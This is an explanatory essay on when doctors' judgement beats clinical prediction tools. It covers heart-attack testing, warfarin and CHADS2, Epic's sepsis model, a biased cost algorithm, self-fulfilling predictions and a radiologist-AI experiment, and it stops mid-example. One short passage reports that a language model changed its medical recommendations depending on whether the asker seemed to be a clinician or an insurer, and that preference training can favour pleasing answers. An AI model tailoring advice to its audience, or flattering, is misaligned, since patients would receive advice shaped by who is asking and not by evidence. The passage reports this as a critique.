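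Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of these visits. Some patients had a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Others went straight to catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can open a blockage at once with a small tube called a stent. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke. About 15% of tested patients went on to have a stent or bypass surgery, and these counted as positive tests.

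The researchers trained a machine-learning model on three-quarters of the patients to predict who would test positive, then checked it on the rest. The model used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including the main symptom and two years of diagnoses and laboratory results. The doctors never saw its predictions, so when they disagreed with the model, they did so without knowing it. They might have chosen differently if they had seen its advice.

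**Doctors ordered too many tests.** Among tested patients, about 1% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk had a positive result, compared with 55% of those in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used such results, along with trial evidence on how much prompt treatment helps, to calculate the cost of each year of life that testing saved.

| Tested patients | Cost per life-year |
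|---|---|
| All | $89,714 |
| Fifth with the lowest predicted risk | $1,352,466 |
| Fifth with the second-lowest risk | $318,603 |
| Fifth with the highest risk | $46,017 |

Testing looked worthwhile on average, but 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common American limit for good value. The doctors may have had reasons for these tests that are not in the records. But if those reasons had been good, more of the results would have been positive.

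**Too few tests.** Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but the authors did not assume that the doctors were wrong about the rest. The model implied that testing the rest would produce 2,738 positive results, which the authors considered implausible in a sample where doctors had found 266.

A check with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, supported their doubt. Doctors often had an ECG to look at, but the main model left ECGs out because many patients had none on file. Adding the recordings for patients who had them lowered predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the untested ones at highest risk. The doctors had been using good information that the main model lacked.

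The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late among untested patients in the next 30 days. Under rules that emergency doctors already use, a 2% risk of such events is high enough to consider testing. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, but it was 15.6% among those with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. These two groups together made up less than 1% of untested patients, but the rate was also above 2% in larger groups with somewhat lower predicted risk.

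A doctor might recognise that a patient is at high risk but decide against the heart test because the patient is too frail for a stent. But doctors usually order an ECG for anyone they suspect of having a heart problem, including frail patients, because it is cheap and harmless and helps them choose drugs. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at high-risk patients who had neither the heart test nor an ECG, and found that 4.3% had an adverse event within 30 days. The rate was 6.6% among high-risk patients who had neither the heart test nor a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. In many of these cases, the doctors do not seem to have suspected heart trouble.

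**The effect of high-testing shifts.** The study also used a natural experiment, in which chance partly determines who is in each group, somewhat as in a randomised trial. Staff on some shifts sent more patients for testing than staff on others, and which staff a patient saw depended on when they arrived. The comparison between shifts allowed for the hour, the day of the week and the time of year. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were no healthier a year later. But among patients at the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of about a third.

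This is the most direct evidence that doctors were missing patients who needed a test, but the effect looks too large. In one of the paper's examples, high-risk patients on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested with the highest-testing shifts and a 16.8% chance with the lowest. For a three-percentage-point increase in testing to reduce deaths by 2.5 percentage points, most of the additional tests would each have had to save a life. Another of the paper's estimates puts the testing rates at 32% and 6%, which would mean about one life saved for every ten or eleven additional tests. That is more believable but still a very large benefit.

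Staff on high-testing shifts may also have been more attentive in other ways. The researchers argue that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too, and they found no sign that it did. Their method also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested.

The study gives stronger evidence that under-testing happens than of how much there is. It estimates that the additional tests worth doing amount to between 16% and almost 100% of the number doctors already do. It also found a similar mixture of needless and missing tests in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. But those records had no ECGs or arrival times, so the study could not repeat its strongest checks on them.

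### The atrial fibrillation study

The heart-attack study could rely on trials showing that prompt treatment of a blockage helps patients. When a treatment also does serious harm, researchers need to know which patients it harms most. Researchers in a long-running study of stroke prevention changed their conclusion about doctors once they took seriously the lack of evidence on this point.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that increases the risk of stroke about fivefold. Warfarin, a drug that reduces clotting, prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding, sometimes in the brain. The CHADS2 score helps doctors decide who should take it. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. American guidelines began basing treatment on the score in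 2006. The score predicts only the risk of stroke, and the guidelines did not explain how to weigh that risk against a patient's risk of bleeding.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine*, studied about 113,000 American veterans with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation and the nearly 5,800 doctors who treated them between 2002 and 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of CHADS2. Before that date, doctors gave warfarin to about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, the share given warfarin fell by 4.9 percentage points among patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points among those with high scores. Even doctors who had mentioned the score departed from its recommendation in more than 40% of cases.

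To find out whether these departures helped, the researchers estimated how much each veteran stood to gain from warfarin. They first analysed patient records from eight randomised trials using a causal forest, a method that searches for types of patient in whom a treatment has a larger or smaller effect. Because the trials had assigned treatment at random, the researchers did not have to compare patients whom doctors had chosen to treat with those they had not. They then applied the estimates from the trials to the veterans.

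On this evidence, the doctors' choice of patients was only slightly better than random. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 13% more strokes without causing more bleeds. An optimal rule, which ranked patients by strokes prevented per bleed caused, would have prevented 47% more.

In October 2020, Abaluck and colleagues reissued the paper as *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* and set out two assumptions behind these figures: that the trial results applied to the veterans, and that doctors were not responding to differences in benefit or harm that the trial data could not reveal. The estimated gains changed in later versions.

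| Version | Gain from the best rule | Gain from strict use of CHADS2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 47% | 13% |
| July 2021 | 24% | 18% |
| November 2022 | 22% | 14% |

The figure fell from 47% to 24% partly because the rule changed. In 2020 the researchers' best rule used estimates of how warfarin's effect on bleeding varied between patients. By 2021 they had concluded that the trials could not reliably show this variation, so the later rules used only the variation in strokes prevented. The 2020 figure for a rule of that kind was 38%. In every version up to this point, though, the researchers concluded that stricter adherence would help patients.

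### How the conclusion changed

In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, a set of slides from February 2025, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues concluded that strict adherence to CHADS2 may do worse than choosing patients at random. The main difference was how they treated the missing evidence on bleeding.

The people in the trials bled less often than the veterans were likely to. About 2.7% of trial patients who did not receive warfarin had a bleed, and the authors put the average risk among the veterans at 5.0%. The veterans whom warfarin would protect best against stroke also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding even without the drug. The trials could not show whether warfarin would cause more additional bleeds in these people than in others. The authors therefore worked out the results under two assumptions:

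- **Unrelated harm:** the additional bleeding that warfarin causes has no connection with how well it prevents strokes in a patient.
- **Proportional harm:** warfarin multiplies each patient's existing bleeding risk by the same factor, so people who already bleed easily suffer the most additional bleeds.

An invented example of 100 patients at high risk of stroke and 100 at low risk shows how much depends on this. Treating everyone would prevent 8 strokes in the high-risk group and 4 in the low-risk group. Under proportional harm, treatment would cause 8 additional bleeds in the high-risk group and 2 in the low-risk group. Under unrelated harm, it would cause 5 in each group. The table compares two ways of preventing six strokes.

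| Patients treated | Strokes prevented | Additional bleeds, unrelated harm | Additional bleeds, proportional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of the 200, chosen at random | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 from the high-risk group | 6 | 3.75 | 6 |

Ranking patients by stroke risk, much as CHADS2 does, and treating those at highest risk first is clearly better than a lottery if the drug's harm is unrelated to its benefit. It is worse than a lottery if the harm is proportional to existing bleeding risk, because the drug then goes to the people most likely to bleed.

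The same reasoning explains why more than 90% of doctors did better than CHADS2 under proportional harm, but none did under unrelated harm. In the 2025 analysis, doctors appeared to weigh warfarin's likely benefit against the patient's bleeding risk. That caution protects patients if warfarin is most dangerous to those who already bleed easily. If it isn't, doctors are withholding the drug from people who would benefit, while sparing them no more harm than other patients would be spared.

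The authors also looked for a rule that would work reasonably well under either assumption. Their rule gives warfarin to patients with large expected benefits, but keeps the average bleeding risk of the treated group equal to that of all patients, so the expected number of additional bleeds is the same under both assumptions. In an abstract for a talk with the same title, Chan reports that this rule may do significantly better than doctors' current decisions. He also reports that ranking patients by how likely doctors in general are to treat them works better than strictly following known guidelines.

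The 2025 results undermine the earlier claim that stricter adherence would help, because that claim needed evidence about bleeding that the trials did not contain. But they do not show that the doctors' departures were right. The authors estimated how doctors make decisions, simulated a population of doctors from those estimates and calculated the strokes and bleeds that would follow. Whether the departures helped patients still depends on which assumption about bleeding is true.

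Trials of cancer drugs have similar gaps. In *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025) found that serious adverse events after starting treatment increased 2.5 times as much for patients near the top of the risk range as for patients near the bottom, but the high-risk patients were a quarter as likely to be in a trial. It is therefore unsafe to assume that warfarin harms high-risk patients no more than the people in trials, although this study does not establish how warfarin's harms are distributed.

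The new conclusion appears in slides and a talk abstract, which give much less detail than the earlier papers. In January 2026 the paper's page at the National Bureau of Economic Research still showed the 2021 abstract, including the claim that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes. The patient records also end in 2013, when newer drugs that may cause less bleeding were just becoming available, so the balance of benefit and harm could be different now.

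### Do doctors' choices contain information the score lacks?

It is easier to test whether doctors know something that the recorded data leave out than whether their overrides help patients. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical test for such knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly identical, and uses the pairs in which the doctor made different decisions. Suppose that in 100 pairs the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to be seriously ill. If she knew nothing beyond the recorded data, she would have admitted the ill patient in about 50 of the pairs. If she did so in 70, she almost certainly noticed something missing from the data.

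The test was also applied to emergency patients with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to identify which of these patients can safely go home. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall, but their decisions contained information that it lacked.

These findings are compatible. A doctor may notice that a patient looks pale and frightened, which the score does not record, but give the wrong weight to the blood results, which the score includes. In the lens-model equation, her C would be above zero but too small to make up for her inconsistency. Following the score alone would then discard useful information, but letting doctors decide without it would reduce accuracy. This is a reason to look for a way to combine the score with the doctor's judgement, but it does not justify leaving every override to the doctor.

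A doctor who tests fewer patients than a model recommends may have misjudged their risk, or she may have set a higher threshold for testing because she worries more about its harms. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out when no threshold can explain a doctor's decisions. Suppose a doctor regularly tests men with a 5% risk of a blockage but not women with a 10% risk. If the test is equally useful and equally harmful for both, no threshold can explain her choices, so she must be misjudging the risk.

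The method depends on that last condition, so a researcher has to decide in advance which characteristics could affect the value of a test and which could affect only the risk. Rambachan allowed for selective labels by calculating a range of possible values for the missing outcomes. He applied the method mainly to New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, and estimated that at least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The method could apply to doctors, but we can't infer from that percentage how many doctors make such mistakes.

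### What separates good departures from bad ones

An override is more likely to be sound if it is based on information the tool does not already include. In the heart-attack study, doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients with the same predicted risk. The predicted risk already reflected the chest pain, so the doctors were in effect counting it twice. The model did not originally include the ECG, and adding it moved the predictions towards the decisions doctors had already made.

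Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that doctors gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack and too little to less noticeable facts, such as past laboratory results and vital signs. A model with 49 variables matched doctors' testing decisions best, but predicting the test results well took 224 variables. A doctor should therefore be wary of overruling a high score just because the patient does not look like a typical case. The score may be high because of many small signs in the record that she would find hard to add up.

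Doctors sometimes override a tool because of a harm it was not designed to predict. A doctor who withholds warfarin because her patient bleeds easily may accept the CHADS2 estimate of stroke risk. Even if that estimate is accurate, her decision could be right or wrong, depending on how much additional bleeding the drug would cause in this patient.

Pressing doctors to do less of something doesn't remove only the bad departures from a rule. In the heart-attack study, doctors on the lowest-testing shifts avoided some waste, because they tested only 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the highest-testing shifts. But they also tested far fewer of the highest-risk patients, who had the most to gain. A hospital that simply rewarded its doctors for ordering fewer tests could expect to lose valuable tests as well as wasteful ones.

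Some doctors also depart from rules more successfully than others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that more experienced doctors matched their testing more closely to patients' risk. This is only a correlation, and it fits poorly with Grove and Meehl's finding that experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with formulas. Skill can matter even where length of experience does not. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) estimated that skill explained 39% of the variation in how radiologists diagnosed pneumonia. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed it more readily, apparently because they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. A rule that made them diagnose pneumonia as rarely as their most skilled colleagues would lead them to miss more cases. Chan and colleagues found that improving skill did more good than a uniform guideline.

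## When does a tool mislead even if it is followed exactly?

If a hospital stopped its doctors from overriding a tool, they would repeat the tool's mistakes, often without any way of seeing them at the bedside. One weakness of CHADS2 is that it ranks patients by stroke risk when nobody knows which of them warfarin harms most. Other tools mislead because their developers built them on another hospital's patients, chose the wrong outcome to predict, or used records in which treatment had already changed the outcome.

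### Poor transfer to new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scans patients' records for signs of sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

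Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The usual measure of how well such a model ranks patients is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, much worse than the company had reported. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it.

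Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic had done its analysis correctly but objected that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

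The first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed an antibiotic, her order raised the score, so the alert could only reflect what she already suspected. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that, at two county emergency departments in Houston, this version detected 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window and gave a median warning time of zero minutes.

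Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 visits and admissions at four health systems. It did better at all four than the first version, whose AUC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But its results still varied considerably from site to site, even though every site had adjusted it beforehand.

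| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row is evidence against a single national rule. A cut-off of 35 that works at MetroHealth in Cleveland would miss many more cases at the Michigan hospital, which has to act on scores as low as 14 to find the same share of cases.

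The last row lowers the results further. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, a cut-off that flags 60% of the remaining cases in Michigan, which make up 70% of the total, flags about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

Even these figures may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large overstatement less likely. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

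Staff can notice for themselves when a tool sends too many alerts. The University of Michigan paused the original alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Missed cases are much harder to notice, because a nurse who sees a septic patient without an alert cannot tell whether this happens in one case in ten or two in three. To find out, the hospital has to check the records of every patient with sepsis.

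Doctors have a similar difficulty when they change workplaces. A doctor trained in a large cancer hospital may expect serious disease too often in a village practice. She can adjust as she gets to know her new patients, but she will rely on impressions, and no one will publish figures on how well she distinguishes patients who have a disease from those who don't.

### The wrong target

A model can predict an outcome accurately and still guide care poorly if that outcome is a substitute for the one that matters. American health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. Many systems selected patients for these programmes with a commercial algorithm that predicted how much each person's care would cost. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sick people usually cost more to treat and billing records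 are easy to obtain.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined this algorithm by comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because Black patients received less of it. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

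The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

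The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that changed only the outcome it predicted, to a combination of health and cost. In those data, this change reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%.

A doctor would have struggled to detect the bias from her own patients. She might have wondered why one very sick woman did not qualify, but to see the pattern she would have needed to compare thousands of people with the same score, using a separate measure of how ill they were. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the bias either, because the algorithm predicted costs well.

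Doctors could also correct the result to some extent, because the programme asked them to consider patients with somewhat lower scores, but the researchers found that doctors undid only a small part of the bias. The problem began in the health system the algorithm learned from, where Black patients were already getting less care for the same illnesses.

### Predictions that reflect past treatment

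In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, hoping that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The models learned that patients who also had asthma were less likely to die, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had likely survived more often because they received intensive hospital care, according to *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025). If hospitals had sent new asthma patients home because of their low scores, those patients would have missed the care that had helped earlier ones survive.

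Caruana and colleagues, whose 2015 paper made the case well known, explained that the team noticed the problem because one of its models produced readable rules. One rule linked asthma to lower risk, which was obviously wrong to anyone who had treated pneumonia. The most accurate model was a neural network, whose workings nobody could read. The team decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that no one would spot. A bedside clinician can therefore catch such an error if it contradicts what she knows and the tool shows her how it reached its prediction. She would have much less to go on if the tool showed her only "low risk".

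Including treatment as a variable in the model, as some models do, does not solve the problem. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk, includes whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old smoker who took them, and her predicted five-year risk was 15%. When they changed only the drug entry to "no", her predicted risk fell to 11%. Stopping the drugs would not protect her. The prediction is higher for people who take them because they tend to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not otherwise include. Leaving treated patients out of the data would not help either, because the model would then be based on people healthy enough not to need the drugs.

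QRISK3 has a subtler version of the fault. Its developers followed patients for years and ignored whether they started statins during that time. Suppose that people like the man in the first section would have an 11% risk without a statin, half of them soon start one, and it cuts their risk by a quarter. The group's observed risk is then 11% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.25), or about 9.6%. A doctor who reads this as the risk without treatment will see nothing odd in it and conclude that the man is below the 10% threshold, when his untreated risk is above it. The numbers are invented, but ignoring statin use does make the score underestimate untreated risk.

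The remedy is to estimate each patient's risk both with and without the treatment. Where randomised trials cannot supply those estimates, researchers can take them from ordinary medical records if they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They cannot confirm this from the records alone.

Clinicians learn from treated patients too. A doctor who has seen many people with asthma recover from pneumonia could conclude that pneumonia isn't very dangerous for them. She is less likely to make this mistake than the model was, because she knows they went to intensive care and has some idea of what would have happened without it.

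### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Once a hospital uses a model to decide whom to treat, the model affects the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this can harm patients even though the model appears as accurate as before, or more accurate.

Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has taken radiotherapy away from the patients it was helping.

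The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. I assume here that radiotherapy does not improve survival in patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 50 | 30 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUC improves. This is because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and withholding treatment has made their outcomes even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would mistake the change for an improvement.

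Checking calibration would reveal a change in this example, since the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But calibration alone could not show whether the change was good or bad. If a heart-attack score leads doctors to give effective drugs to high-risk patients, fewer of them have heart attacks than the score predicted, so helping patients can worsen both the score's calibration and its AUC.

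van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. Suppose a model was well calibrated on past patients and remains so after doctors start using it to choose treatments. Then either it has not changed anyone's treatment, or it has changed treatment only for groups in whom the treatment makes no difference. Any useful change would have altered the outcomes, and the old predictions would no longer fit them.

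The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model divides patients into two groups and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real practice is more complicated, so a hospital cannot tell from a change in AUC alone whether the model helps or harms patients. The researchers recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

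This problem is older than AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes it in comatose patients. A doctor predicts a poor outcome, the team withdraws life support because of it, and the patient dies. If the prediction was wrong, nobody finds out. The doctor at the bedside is especially badly placed to notice, because every such death seems to confirm her judgement.

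A fixed rule could make the problem of self-fulfilling predictions worse by removing the exceptions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO (a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to anyone with a predicted chance of survival under 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received the treatment. When doctors are free to treat patients despite a low predicted chance of survival, some of those patients may survive and show that the prediction was wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests using such cases to separate the model's accuracy from its influence, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions affected. With those precautions, it argues, AI predictions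 might be no more self-fulfilling than clinicians' own.

### Rare outcomes

A tool with none of these faults can still mislead if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and 100 of 10,000 patients will have the event.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Cleared | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

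The tool flags 2,060 people, of whom 80 (3.9%) have the event, and misses 20 of the 100 people who will have it. Sepsis is somewhat more common than the event in this example, but most alerts for it can still be false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which seems to evaluate the second version of Epic's sepsis model, reports that 3.3% of patients had sepsis and that there were about six false alerts for each true one.

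Whether 3.9% is too low depends on what happens to the people flagged. By the threshold formula in the first section, acting on the flag does more good than harm if the benefit to someone who would have the event is at least 25 times the harm to someone who would not. A friendly phone call could easily meet that standard, but detaining people in hospital probably would not.

When a service uses a risk score to ration care, wrongly clearing people is a more serious danger than wrongly flagging them. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It asks them instead to assess each person's needs and how to keep them safe. Suicide after self-harm is rare enough for the table's arithmetic to apply, so a service that treated only flagged patients would treat 1,980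 people because of false alarms and turn away 20 of the 100 who would die.

The rarity of suicide cannot be the whole reason for the guideline, because NICE also rejects using the tools to predict repeated self-harm, which is much more common. A person who has harmed themselves may need help whether or not they will do it again.

The same arithmetic applies to a psychiatrist who sorts patients into high and low risk by judgement, so replacing the tool with her prediction would help only if she were far more accurate. The guideline also rejects sorting people into low, medium and high risk to decide on their care. She would learn little about her misses from experience, because only about one in 400 of the people cleared in the table has the event. To count the misses, a service would have to follow up everyone it had cleared.

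### Copying medical text

A language model learns first by predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of human writing. If the collection includes medical notes, the model can learn to write a treatment plan much as a doctor would. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, explains why this is different from learning which treatment works. In simplified notation, the two tasks are:

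treating: choose the t that maximises E[U | do(t), x]

imitating: choose t with probability P(doctors chose t | x)

Here x is what is known about the patient, t is a treatment and U is how well the patient fares by their own standards. The expression do(t) means that doctors give t to everyone with those characteristics, as in one arm of a randomised trial. The second line does not contain U, so a model can copy doctors' choices perfectly without any information about what happened to their patients.

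Weisenthal imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins based only on cholesterol. A model trained on their notes would do the same and write convincingly about it, even if many patients with ordinary cholesterol would benefit more from the drugs.

Companies also train chatbots on which answers people prefer, but an answer people like can still be bad for the patient. Weisenthal cites evidence that a model's medical recommendations changed depending on whether the person asking seemed to be a clinician or an insurance agent, even though a drug's effect on a given patient does not depend on who is asking. Training a model on correct answers to medical questions is better, but those answers can only be as good as the evidence behind them.

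Medical text includes the results of trials, so a model that has learned from them, or can look up a guideline, may recommend the right drug for a good reason. Weisenthal accepts that imitating people can reflect evidence when those people used it. That may be enough to give useful advice about a well-studied drug such as a statin. Imitation is much less useful where the evidence is thin, because the model then has only doctors' habits to copy.

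Developers could add outcomes from later notes to the training data, but they would then face the problem that PREDICT has with blood-pressure drugs. Doctors give sicker patients more treatment, which can make the treatment look harmful. Chatbot companies can solve the equivalent problem by trying different answers on millions of users, but trying different drugs on patients in that way requires the safeguards of a trial.

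Clinicians will often notice if a language model recommends something that no colleague would do, but they are much less likely to notice when it repeats a mistake their colleagues also make, because the advice will sound like good practice. Doctors also learn a great deal by copying one another, so they can share the same mistakes. An audit that scored the model by its agreement with doctors would count those mistakes as correct.

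## Do clinicians decide better when shown an AI prediction?

Most plans for medical AI assume that a clinician and a tool will do better together than either alone. The tool has learned from more cases than any doctor will see, while the doctor can examine the patient and notice things not in the data. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, a framework for hospitals published in 2026, describes the two as deeply complementary and points to a growing number of studies in which the pair did best.

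This expectation combines two claims: that doctors do better with the tool than without it, and that doctors with the tool do better than the tool alone. If only the first is true, a hospital would get more accurate decisions from the tool alone.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested both claims with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first version 2023, latest August 2026). Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group.

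The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford, using software much like their own. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to give its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI did not have.

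The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The experiment can show what trained professionals do with predictions that are better than most of their own, but the model is too old to show how accurate current AI image readers are.

To judge accuracy, the researchers needed a correct answer for every patient. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and the available test results have the problem of selective labels, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%.

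"Accurate" in this study therefore means agreeing with a panel of senior specialists, who could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers used other reference diagnoses, including one based on the other participants' readings, and when they kept only the cases where the panel reached a clear decision.

The main analysis covered two broad findings, an airspace opacity (a cloudy area that may be fluid, pus or blood in the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or the area around it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information, although the possible gain over the AI alone was modest.

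When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates closer to them, reducing the average gap by 18%. But their estimates came no closer to the specialists' diagnoses on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer.

The clinical history did help, bringing the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the reference diagnoses, or roughly one percentage point. Some of this gain may come from the study's design, because the specialists who set the reference had read the same histories. Even so, the radiologists made better use of a few notes and blood results than of an AI prediction that was more accurate than most of their own estimates.

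### When the AI helped and when it did harm

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI's predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, but when it was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about treatment and follow-up. The prediction also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, but harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there and were right more often than not.

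Unfamiliarity with the tool does not obviously explain the result. Before they started, the radiologists learned how CheXpert had performed against other radiologists, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the films, so they were not unusually weak or careless.

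About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. A later analysis of the same data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Another analysis found larger gains among radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The harm is puzzling because more information should not make a perfect reasoner worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, an error called automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

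To see why the second error matters, suppose that 10% of patients like this one have an opacity, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the film that is four times as common in patients with an opacity as in patients without one. Multiplying the odds by this 4, called the likelihood ratio, gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

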